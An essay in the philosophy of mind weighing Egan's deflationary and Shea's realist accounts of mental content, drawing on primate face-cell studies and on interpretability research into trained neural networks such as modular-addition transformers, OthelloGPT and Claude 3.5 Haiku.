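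This works well for the squirrel at the bird feeder. A state in its brain occurs when the feeder is full, whether the squirrel has seen, smelled or heard the nuts, and the movements that follow usually end with the squirrel eating. This covers all twelve histories without mentioning representation. It also covers failures, such as when the smell of nuts lingers around an empty feeder. The state then occurs without the full feeder that normally goes with it, and the squirrel makes a trip that gets it food only when the feeder is full. It is hard to see what saying "the squirrel misrepresented the feeder as full" would add.

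Egan's explanation works because it includes both the vehicle and its correlation with the full feeder. It therefore describes much more than the squirrel's insides, and it gets its unity from the same relation to the world as Shea's explanation does.

Shea expected an objection like this and gave two replies in his book. The first is that explanations of behaviour would be complicated if they used the ingredients of his theory, such as correlation, robustness and stabilisation, separately and ignored their tendency to occur together. A biologist would also lose the inferences she can make about Jayla the chickadee, because a list of ingredients gives her no reason to expect one when she finds another.

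Shea's second reply concerns someone who accepts that the ingredients occur together, and that this explains success and failure, but refuses to call the result representation. Shea thinks this person has conceded everything his argument requires and is only arguing about a label.

Egan denies that the dispute is merely verbal. She claims that the cluster of ingredients explains the animal's success by itself and that content is not essential to the explanation. Shea says that psychologists' generalisations link representations to one another and to the world. Egan thinks "representations" here can only refer to the vehicles, which scientists identify by their roles in processing, because otherwise Shea would be assuming the point at issue.

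Shea has the better argument on this point, and it resembles Artiga's defence of teleosemantics. If having content consists in having all the ingredients Egan cites, then citing them without using the word "content" can't show that content adds nothing to the explanation.

But Egan doesn't cite all of them. Her ecological component consists mostly of correlations under normal conditions, and Shea points out in his reply to her that we can't tell from correlations which robust outcomes are successes. The faulty toy device that reliably stopped at 9 raised the same problem. Shea gets the standard of success from stabilising processes or design.

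In the discussion of Egan's Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, a reader objected that a theorist can't choose the relevant correlations without already interpreting the system. Egan replied that the theorist starts from an ability, such as seeing where things are, and looks for environmental conditions that correlate with exercising it successfully. She agreed that scientists describe this ability in terms of content, but said it doesn't follow that their explanation of it uses content too.

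That is correct, just as a chemist can explain why a wine tastes of vanilla without mentioning taste in her account of the molecules. But Shea and Egan still disagree about more than words. Shea holds that the squirrel has failed if it arrives at an empty feeder, whether or not anybody is studying it, while Egan holds that the squirrel's state is mistaken only relative to a gloss. Egan is right that the dispute is substantive, although it concerns what makes a state correct or incorrect more than what explains the squirrel's movements.

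Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, objects more broadly that although Shea shows that content does better than an explanation in terms of proximal causes, there are other explanations without content. Dynamical systems theory, for example, uses equations to describe how an animal and its surroundings change together. Salay suspects that factorised explanations are straw men. They are certainly not the only rivals, and Egan's explanation of the squirrel is a better one, but it is better because it restores the relation to the distal world that the factorised explanation splits up.

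### Two kinds of face cell

Heemskerk accepts Egan's standards for the theory proper and argues that content sometimes meets them. His example is Chang and Tsao's *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), a study of how monkeys' brains encode faces.

Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand, such as the outline of the face and the positions of the eyes, on photographs of 200 faces. They used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of features that account for most of the variation in a dataset, and kept 50 dimensions, so that each face became a list of 50 numbers. Of these, 25 described shape, meaning where the landmarks were, and 25 described appearance, meaning the texture and colouring that remained after they removed differences in shape.

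The researchers generated 2,000 faces from this space and showed them to two macaques while recording from 205 neurons, according to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*. Scientific American's *How We Save Face* reports that 106 of these cells were in one patch of the brain and 99 in another. Cells in the first patch, ML/MF, responded mostly to shape, and those in the second, AM, mostly to appearance, though each patch had some cells of both kinds. Using the activity of these cells, the researchers could very accurately reconstruct the face a monkey was looking at.

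Each cell's response followed a simple rule, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes as

*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀

Here **f** is the list of numbers for the face, **c** is a list of weights that describes what the cell is sensitive to, and *c*₀ is a constant. The dot means we multiply each number by its weight and add the results. Suppose there were only one dimension of shape and one of appearance. A shape cell might have the weights (3, 0) and an appearance cell (0, 3), both with a constant of 10.

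| Face (shape, appearance) | Shape cell | Appearance cell |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 16 | 13 |
| (2, 4), the same face with different skin | 16 | 22 |
| (5, 1), a different face with the original skin | 25 | 13 |

Heemskerk points out that both types of cell compute the same kind of function, a dot product. Chang and Tsao wrote that the fundamental difference between the two regions was what the cells encoded, not the coding scheme. So they seem to have told the two types of cell apart by content, which Egan says scientists don't do.

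A defender of Egan could reply that the cells compute different functions after all, because multiplying by (3, 0) differs from multiplying by (0, 3). Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which record how each cell responds to shape or appearance in the outside world. Without knowing how the cells respond to these features, we couldn't tell what either one contributes to recognising a face.

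Heemskerk is right that the mathematics isn't enough, but Egan's theory proper also includes correlations between internal states and the world. One cell's firing varies with the shape of the face and the other's with its skin, and these correlations distinguish the two cells. Heemskerk replies that the ecological component of Egan's theory is much looser, and would include faces in general or anything that goes along with them. It is unclear why it has to be so loose. Shape in Chang and Tsao's technical sense is a property of things in the world, so a correlation with it is as much an ecological fact as a correlation with faces.

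Heemskerk also tries to show that a change in content would change the system itself, as Egan requires. He imagines that all faces become as flat as a mannequin's, that each face gives off a particular sound instead, and that the former shape cells now respond to these sounds. The monkey either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them in a new way, so the system has changed in both cases. But the signals reaching the cells have also changed, as have the receptors that supply them. These causal changes would explain the difference in what the monkey does, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the content. In Egan's own examples, the mechanism stays the same and only its surroundings vary.

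### What the brain can decode

The most useful part of Heemskerk's argument is his answer to the charge that scientists choose contents to suit themselves. He proposes that a state can represent only what the rest of the system can decode from it. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but the neurons it connects to respond identically to all rates of 50 or more. An experimenter could read the colour from the first neuron's firing rate, but the rest of the brain could not, so the neuron doesn't represent the difference between green and blue to the brain. This limit depends on the system, whatever the experimenter wants to explain.

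The proposal rules out many correlations that Egan's ecological component allows, but it doesn't always agree with Shea's theory. Heemskerk suggests that a toad may be able to decode only the presence of little black dots, even though flies are what make its feeding succeed. The toad's state would then represent dots by his test, but something nutritious by Shea's. Both tests appeal to objective facts, and they give different answers because one concerns what the toad can tell apart and the other what its behaviour has been good for. This lends some support to Egan's view that the facts alone don't determine which relation fixes content.

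The evidence from face cells is also less complete than the argument requires. Heemskerk acknowledges that Chang and Tsao showed mainly what researchers could decode, and that the monkey's brain decoding the same thing is still a hypothesis. In a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, Rossion and Taubert (2017) argued that the claim to have cracked the code for recognising individual faces was not substantiated.

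Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed three macaques 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each, and recorded from 310 cells in ML and 153 in AM. They described the images with 60 dimensions taken from an artificial neural network. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds, the cells responded to faces by the same rule as to other objects, one suited to detecting whether a face was there. Then, for faces only, the rule changed in less than 20 milliseconds. In 62 per cent of the ML cells and 57 per cent of the AM cells, the response to the main dimensions reversed direction, and the cells began to respond to finer features that distinguish one face from another.

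A single cell can therefore have different weights at different moments, so its early and late responses would need separate contents, such as "there is a face" and "it is this face". This is a natural way to describe the result, and the late responses did let the researchers reconstruct individual faces better. But the monkeys only looked at the pictures and had no task to perform. Heemskerk's test requires some other part of the brain to use the early response for detection and the late one for recognition, and the experiment doesn't show this.

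### Real vehicles without real contents

Experiments of this kind raise a different problem for Egan. Before Shi and colleagues looked at the timing, a cell's average firing rate would have been the natural candidate for the vehicle. They had to divide the response into short periods, and they could see where to divide it only by comparing the firing with features of the pictures. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists generally find vehicles in this way. Researchers look for activity that correlates with what they provisionally take to be the content, then revise their view of the content and the vehicle together. They may conclude that the vehicle is the timing of the spikes instead of their number, or a whole population of cells instead of one. Mace and Roskies doubt that vehicles can be real and part of the theory while contents are neither,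 if contents help to pick out the vehicles. They suspect that Egan will have to be a realist about both or a pragmatist about both.

Egan already says that content can guide a search for mechanisms, and she can answer that how scientists find something is a separate question from what it does. A plumber may find a pipe by tapping on the wall, but the sound doesn't help explain how the pipe carries water. Mace and Roskies accept that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms, but they think it would be a mistake to base an account of the science on that theory alone.

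Egan's answer works only if something besides content can make one choice of vehicle correct, and often something can. If cells further along respond to the timing of spikes and not to their number, then timing is the correct choice, and an experimenter can check this by varying each separately. So vehicle realism doesn't need content realism, provided such experiments give clear results. Where several ways of dividing up the activity work equally well, Egan's vehicles are as indeterminate as the frog's contents, and she would have to treat them the same way.

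Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, also argues that deflationary views like Egan's either fail to capture what scientists do or collapse into realism or eliminativism, the view that there are no representations. His criticism of the receptor notion did not commit him to rejecting representation altogether. According to Heemskerk, Ramsey also argues that we should tolerate some indeterminacy in content, and that we can be right to attribute content to a state even if that content could change.

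*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if talk of representations is only convenient labelling, the main reason for positing them disappears, and we should conclude that some thinking has no content. Egan would disagree because she thinks the vehicles are still worth positing for what they cause. But her vehicles count as representations only because someone assigns contents to them. Without those contents, a place cell and a relay would differ only in how complicated their causal roles were.

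Egan accepts something close to this. She says that a successful explanation of how we represent things has to end in terms that don't mention representation, just as biochemists explain life without a life force. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks content must be a basic ingredient of the world. Shea doesn't think that, and the comparison supports his view at least as well, because biochemists explained what living things are made of and how they work without concluding that being alive was only a convenient description.

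### What could settle the question

Experiments can show which conditions a state correlates with, whether other parts of the brain use that correlation, and what happens to behaviour when an experimenter disturbs it. Egan and Shea both care about these results, but they would accept the same ones. Both expect the frog to snap at the pellet and the squirrel to visit the empty feeder, and no recording from either animal would show whose view is right.

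Looking at how scientists talk doesn't help much either. Bechtel argues that researchers who study place cells aim to discover what the cells represent. Egan replies that the real achievement is finding which places the cells respond to and how they affect behaviour, and that the rest is gloss. The philosopher Michael Rescorla argues that theories which treat perception as a form of statistical inference identify perceptual states by what they represent, for instance as estimates of an object's shape. Egan replies that these theories don't yet describe any internal structures, so they aren't committed to representations. Each reply is reasonable, but together they make her view difficult to test, because she can call content a gloss when a theory describes a mechanism and say it is too early to tell when a theory doesn't.

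Shea's view is more vulnerable to evidence, because biologists could find that the ingredients of content often occur without one another in nature. If most robust behaviour worked like the embryo's backup mechanisms, or if most states that bridge many inputs had no history of guiding successful behaviour, learning that a state had content would tell us little about what else to expect. We would then do better to list the ingredients separately. If the ingredients usually occur together, Shea's category is useful, though Egan could still use it under another name.

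The two views also lead us to expect different things of scientists who agree on the facts. Suppose one group studies how toads detect prey, another studies why they thrive in a certain pond, and both know everything about the toad's brain, diet and past. If Egan is right, the groups could keep attributing different contents to the same T5-2 cells, and neither would have reason to think the other mistaken. If Shea is right, at least one group would need to correct its attribution.

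## Trained neural networks

When philosophers ask what content adds to a complete causal description of a monkey's brain, they have to imagine the description, because nobody has one. Engineers have such a description for every artificial neural network, since they can read all its internal numbers, calculate what it will do with any input and change any part of it. Yet they typically don't know how the network performs its task, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Networks are therefore a good place to find out what content adds for someone who already has the causal description.

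A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result, which is called its activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

### What training stabilises

A network usually starts with random weights. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a number that is higher when the output is worse, and reduce it by gradient descent. For each weight *w*, a computer works out how the loss *L* would change if that weight changed slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

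*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has one weight, its output is *wx*, and the loss is (*wx* − *y*)², where *y* is the target. If *w* = 1, *x* = 2 and *y* = 6, the output is 2 and the slope of the loss is −16. With η = 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. Another step raises the output to 4.56. The same procedure trains large language models, which have billions of weights. In the longest stage of their training, the target is the next word of some existing text.

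Training by reward fits Shea's account of learning from feedback well. The network produces an answer, a human rater or an automatic test scores it, and the weights change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Next-word prediction fits less neatly, because training can make the right word more likely even if the network has never produced it. But the final weights are there because they, and small changes to them, led to good predictions earlier. A past outcome therefore helps to explain a present disposition, as Shea's theory requires.

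It is harder to say which outcome training stabilises. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that current models train in several stages with different losses, and that people use them for tasks nobody trained them on. Models also undergo something like selection, since less successful ones soon fall out of use. A chatbot might thus have the functions of predicting text, pleasing raters and completing tasks, all involving the same weights.

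These functions can conflict. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that when engineers train a model to give accurate answers, its success depends on how the world is, so its internal states can come to represent the world. That is plausible if a reliable test scores the answers. But suppose human raters score them instead, and all the raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training then rewards the answer "Sydney". By Shea's rule, training directly stabilises the raters' approval, and it stabilises truth only to the extent that raters can recognise it.

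Training also leaves much about a network's internals undetermined. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that if a network's input-output behaviour doesn't determine some property of its internal encoding, the value of its training loss doesn't either. For example, an engineer could double every activation in one hidden layer and halve the weights that read them, and neither the outputs nor the loss would change. Researchers therefore have to examine the internal states to learn what they do.

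### Clusters as vehicles

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) proposes that the vehicles of content in a trained network are clusters of activation patterns in a hidden layer. If the layer has 80 units, each pattern is a point in an 80-dimensional space, and after training the points for different samples often fall into clusters. Shea treats the clusters as vehicles because points that are close together have similar effects on the next layer. He chooses them over single units because two networks trained on the same task can form the same clusters even with very different weights. An earlier version of the proposal appears in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003).

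A cluster represents the property that the training samples in it share and that distinguishes them from other samples, as long as this property is relevant to the network's task. Shea's example is NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to convert written English into speech sounds. Its targets were individual sounds, but its hidden layer also came to separate vowels from consonants.

Shea's argument that such clusters have content rests on how networks deal with new samples. A new sample produces an input pattern that the network has never received. If the sample still falls into the right cluster and leads to the right output, this is unlikely to be luck. It does so because it shares a relevant property with the old samples and the cluster tracks this property. If a consonant falls into the vowel cluster, the network has misrepresented it, and the output will usually be wrong too.

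He contrasts this with a well-known story about a network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks and then failed completely on a new batch. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light. Anyone who thought its states represented tanks would have expected it to succeed on the new photographs.

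*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that theories based on function explain the content of a system's states but take for granted that the system is already organised to use them. Shea's discussion of NETtalk in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* suggests a reply. He argues that before training, the network's hidden units merely correlated with many features of the text. The training procedure then built vowel and consonant clusters out of these correlations, and every step has a causal explanation that doesn't mention content.

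Newer networks probably have vehicles other than clusters. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, contains components called attention heads that compare activations with one another. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, suggests that in transformers both directions in activation space and distances between activations can carry content. He adds that a distance represents something only if some operation uses it, as attention heads do. Shea places the same condition on the links between place cells.

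Researchers often call whatever they find inside a network a "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that the word sometimes refers to a vehicle, such as a direction in the space of activations, and sometimes to a content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, and think that different divisions may suit different purposes. Methods for finding features can produce a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the experimenter's settings.

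### Why decoding is not enough

The usual tool for finding content in a network is a probe, a small second network that researchers train to read some property from the first network's activations. Harding's example concerns BERT, a language model from 2018. Suppose BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To test such explanations, Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

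- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property.

A successful probe shows that a network's activations carry information about the probed property. For example, if half of the words in a sample are nouns and half are verbs, there is one bit of uncertainty about each word's part of speech. If the probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the part of speech.

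A network may not use the information that a probe can decode from its activations, just as a brain may be unable to decode what an experimenter can. If the next layer multiplies an activation by zero, a probe can still read that activation even though it has no effect on the output. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that what follows from a probe's success is much less obvious than researchers often assume.

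Harding therefore intervenes on the activations to test whether BERT uses the information. The researcher changes them so that no suitable probe can decode the part of speech as well as before, leaves the other information alone, and checks whether BERT's judgements get worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher edits the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, its misrepresentation of "waltzes" as a noun explains why it misjudged the grammar.

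Removing one property without disturbing others is difficult, because the same units often carry information about many properties. Removing information about whether nouns are singular may also scramble information about which noun goes with which verb. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes a useful safeguard, comparing each removal with the removal of an equally large random set of features. Removal can also be incomplete. The method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes only what a linear probe can detect from a weighted sum of the activations, so the property may survive in some other form.

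Some researchers argue that larger models increasingly represent one shared reality, because similarities between their internal states grow with size. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that two networks can organise their states similarly without our knowing what any state is about. They cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that chance similarities also grow with size. When Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, though some more local similarity remained.

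Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions like Harding's but thinks Shea is wrong to tie representation to success. A person who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, yet still has a map. Yetman therefore requires only that the state make robust behaviour possible. The example is convincing for maps that already have content because cartographers and other users have given it to them. It helps less with a new internal state that nobody has interpreted. As with the toy device that always stopped at 9, robustness alone doesn't settle what would count as a mistake.

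### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have almost completely worked out how at least one small network computes its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the answer is 37. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

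By about the 1,400th pass through the data, the network had memorised the training pairs but failed on the others. Many thousands of passes later, it began to answer those correctly too. In the terms used for the toy devices, training turned a lookup table into a system that calculates.

The calculation resembles adding hours on a clock. Eight o'clock is an angle of 240 degrees and seven hours is a turn of 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, or three o'clock. The network turns each number *a* into the sine and cosine of the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, and combines them using the identity

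cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). It then gives each possible answer *c* a score that is roughly a weighted sum of cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five. If every weight were 1, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it would score about −2.

The internal states for *a* + *b* are therefore almost the same for all 113 pairs that have the same answer. This pattern unifies many cases, and a list of the network's more than 200,000 weights wouldn't reveal it. But the contents used in this explanation are numbers and angles, which Egan would call mathematical contents, and as with her adder, the numbers could be counts of anything.

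Knowing the circuit also lets a researcher predict errors that can't be predicted just from knowing that the network represents the sum. The formula implies that if every frequency except *k* = 14 were removed, the network would be much more likely to confuse 37 with 45 or 29 than with 38. Since 14 × 8 = 112, which is one short of 113, numbers eight apart have almost the same angle at this frequency. Someone who knew only that the network represented the sum might expect near misses, such as 38 instead of 37.

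This case is less settled than it first seemed. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the design produce networks that solve the same problem by a different calculation with circles. McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the different solutions are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Either way, all these networks had the same task, so the task didn't determine the details of the calculation. The numbers also lie around circles instead of forming clusters, so Shea's 2007 proposal would cover these networks only if it allowed vehicles other than clusters.

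### A board the network never sees

In Othello, players take turns to place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from millions of random legal games. It received only the names of squares and had to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. It did almost as well when trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which counts against the idea that it had memorised games.

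The researchers trained probes on the network's activations to determine whether each square was empty, black or white. Their non-linear probes misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26.2 per cent when the network had random weights. They then edited the activations so that the probe detected a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if the edits had had no effect. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

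Before anyone knew which circuit calculated legal moves, researchers used the rules of Othello and the claim "this state represents a black disc on that square" to work out which of the network's predictions should change. Different orders of moves can also lead to the same position, so the state of the board connects many different inputs with the same set of legal moves.

Li's linear probes failed on more than 20 per cent of squares, which raised the suspicion that the non-linear probe was computing part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked very well if they distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white. This makes sense for a network that has to predict both players' moves in turn. Its states seem to represent "mine" and "yours", and the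 original researchers had guessed the wrong content.

A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, reported that much of the network's calculation consists of separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board. If so, damaging one rule could cause errors on only one kind of position, as a fault in one row of a lookup table would. Training data also matter. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced some moves with other legal ones. A network trained on random games kept making legal moves, but one trained on championship games soon made illegal ones.

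In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal next moves. This fits the task the networks were originally trained on, since a network that has to name a legal move doesn't need to distinguish two boards that allow the same ones. Saying that a network represents the board therefore lets us predict the effects of edits well, but it is a poor guide to what the network will learn next.

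### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly gave Austin. A model could do this in one step, by associating "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin", or in two, by first working out that the state is Texas.

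To find out, the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model and traced which of its features affected which others. Some features that are active for Texas were on a path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed these features in the original model and put in the California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both methods.

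A circuit diagram with numbered but unlabelled features would show that feature 1 affects feature 2, but not which feature to insert to get the answer "Sacramento". Once researchers know that a feature goes with California, they can predict the effect of using it in a question it didn't come from, and the prediction covers any city in the state. Egan could cite the feature's correlation with mentions of California instead of saying that it represents California, as she could for the squirrel and the full feeder.

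The study contains other cases of bridging. Some of the same features were active when the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, though the inputs had nothing on the surface in common. When the model added 36 and 59, it used features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. These features were also active when it had to work out the year of a journal volume, though no sum appeared in the text.

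The researchers say their method gave them a satisfying account of what the model does for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in sometimes works differently from the original model, so the edits to the original model are better evidence than the diagrams.

### Orbits without forces

Accurate behaviour can also suggest that a network represents something it does not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

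Newton explained such orbits by a force proportional to the product of two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. If the network had used states that represented this force to predict orbits, it should have been easy to train it further to output the force. The researchers tried this and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. They found strange formulas that differed from one set of solar systems to another, and none was Newton's.

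Someone who said that the network represented gravitational force would therefore have expected a transfer that didn't happen. Training had stabilised only the prediction of positions, and a network can continue an ellipse without calculating a force. The result doesn't rule out a state in the network that correlated with force, because further training tests what a network learns easily, not what it currently uses. Still, "it predicts orbits from regularities in earlier positions" is a better description of what the network did than "it understands gravity".

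*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the limitation lies partly in how the network is set up. The researchers trained transformers to predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to the earlier positions. The networks then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When the researchers also limited each prediction to the last few positions, the networks developed internal states that corresponded to Newtonian forces. With a long history, a network can extend the curve, but with only the last few positions it has to work out how the planet is accelerating. All these networks predicted orbits, so the researchers had to test their internal states to find out which ones represented forces.

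### Mappings that fit too easily

Many of these studies match a network's internal states with the steps of an algorithm. Researchers test the match by taking the state that one input produces, putting it into the network while it processes another input, and seeing whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. The swap from Texas to California was an informal test of this kind.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can map any network to any algorithm if they place no limit on the mapping between states and steps. In one experiment, the team tested language models with random weights on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, but the team trained a flexible mapping that passed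 the swapping test in 100 per cent of cases.

This is possible because the mapping can compute what the network is supposed to compute. A network usually has slightly different activations for every input, so a complicated mapping can assign each input's activations whatever value the algorithm requires. The mapping can also learn which activations lead to which outputs, and the swap can put the network into states it would never reach by itself.

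The result is a version of the old problem that structural correspondences are easy to find, and it affects intervention as well as decoding. One reply is to allow only linear mappings, which rules out the worst cases but assumes that networks encode things linearly. The Othello network seemed to have no linear encoding of its board until someone labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

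Harding's account suggests a better-motivated limit: a probe should be no more powerful than the layers that read the activations, because it is meant to stand in for the rest of the network. If those layers are linear, the probe should be linear too. Harding admits that nobody yet has a full account of which probes qualify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer, and not only its outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), recommend judging a mapping partly by how well it generalises. A mapping that had merely memorised the right activations would be useless for new inputs.

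Shea's theory gives a further reason not to attribute representations to random networks. A model that can't complete the sentence about Mary produces no robust outcome for its states to explain, and training has given it no function, so a representation of "Mary" would explain nothing. But the theory doesn't settle which algorithm a trained network uses when it performs well and two different algorithms fit it. Researchers then need edits to the network that would have different results under each algorithm. If they find none, there may be no fact about which one the network uses.

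### What is distal for a system trained on text

Everything a text-only language model receives or produces is a string of words or parts of words. If its states represent Texas, they represent something it has never been in contact with.

Bender and Koller (2020) illustrated the problem with an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut. Bender and Koller deny that its signals mean anything to it.

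*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) considers whether such correspondences could provide the missing connection. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models have similar activations for the names of similar colours. Gurnee and Tegmark read the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations. But the way people use colour words also reflects how similar the colours are. The model's states might therefore correspond to patterns in language, and to colours only because those patterns do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that a mapping from internal states to the world doesn't establish that the model represents the world.

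Williams thinks the question depends on which correspondence explains the model's success. A model that predicts text succeeds by giving the next word a high probability, so a correspondence with patterns in language often seems to explain its success more directly. Shea chose "food" as the content of the frog's state for the same kind of reason.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people produced the text while seeing, moving around and interacting with one another, so the text carries indirect information about the world. Most people also learn about quarks and ancient cities from what others have written. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) adds a thought experiment in which a network learns to predict recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. The network would have far richer data than a language model, but would still learn only from recordings.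 Images and sounds alone are therefore not enough to connect a network's states with the world.

Suppose Texas moves its capital from Austin to Houston, and a model trained before the move still answers "Austin". This is a mistake if the model's function is to give users accurate answers, but not if its function is to continue texts like those it trained on. The weights and activations are the same in both cases. So if a model has both functions, there may be no single answer to whether its Texas features are about a place or about the use of a word.

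Bridging somewhat narrows what an internal state could represent. If the same internal state is active for "Texas", for the Chinese name for Texas and for a question about Dallas that doesn't mention Texas, it doesn't represent one particular word. It could still represent a role that many words play in text. The case for distal content is stronger when a system's success depends on something other than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots trained on a combination of images, instructions and movements, some of whose internal states persist because they lead to successful actions.

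### Comparing the networks

| Network | Robustness | Internal complexity | Source of function | What content adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Correct for trained and new pairs, but only one kind of input | Several frequencies combined in one calculation | Training on correct remainders | Little beyond the mathematics |
| Othello, random games | High: many orders of moves, and edited boards that no game could reach | States for individual squares, with many local rules | Training on the next move | A great deal about edits, less about further learning |
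| Claude 3.5 Haiku, capitals | High: different cities and wordings | An intermediate step alongside a direct association | Training on text, then on judgements of its answers | A great deal where researchers have confirmed the step |
| Vafa's orbit network | High for new orbits, low for forces | Mostly unknown | Training on the next position | "Force" leads to false predictions |

As with the Rube Goldberg thermostat, complexity alone doesn't make representational content useful here. The addition network performs an intricate calculation, but its inputs have no common source in the world for content to identify. The Othello network is more like the computer-guided missile because it tracks a board position that is missing from its current input and that many different sequences of moves can produce.

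Where a network's function comes from again explains little of the difference, since most of these networks learned by predicting what comes next. If an engineer retrained the Othello network to output only illegal moves and it kept its states for the squares, a researcher could still predict the effects of editing those states. Only what counts as a mistake would differ, as it did between the two missiles.
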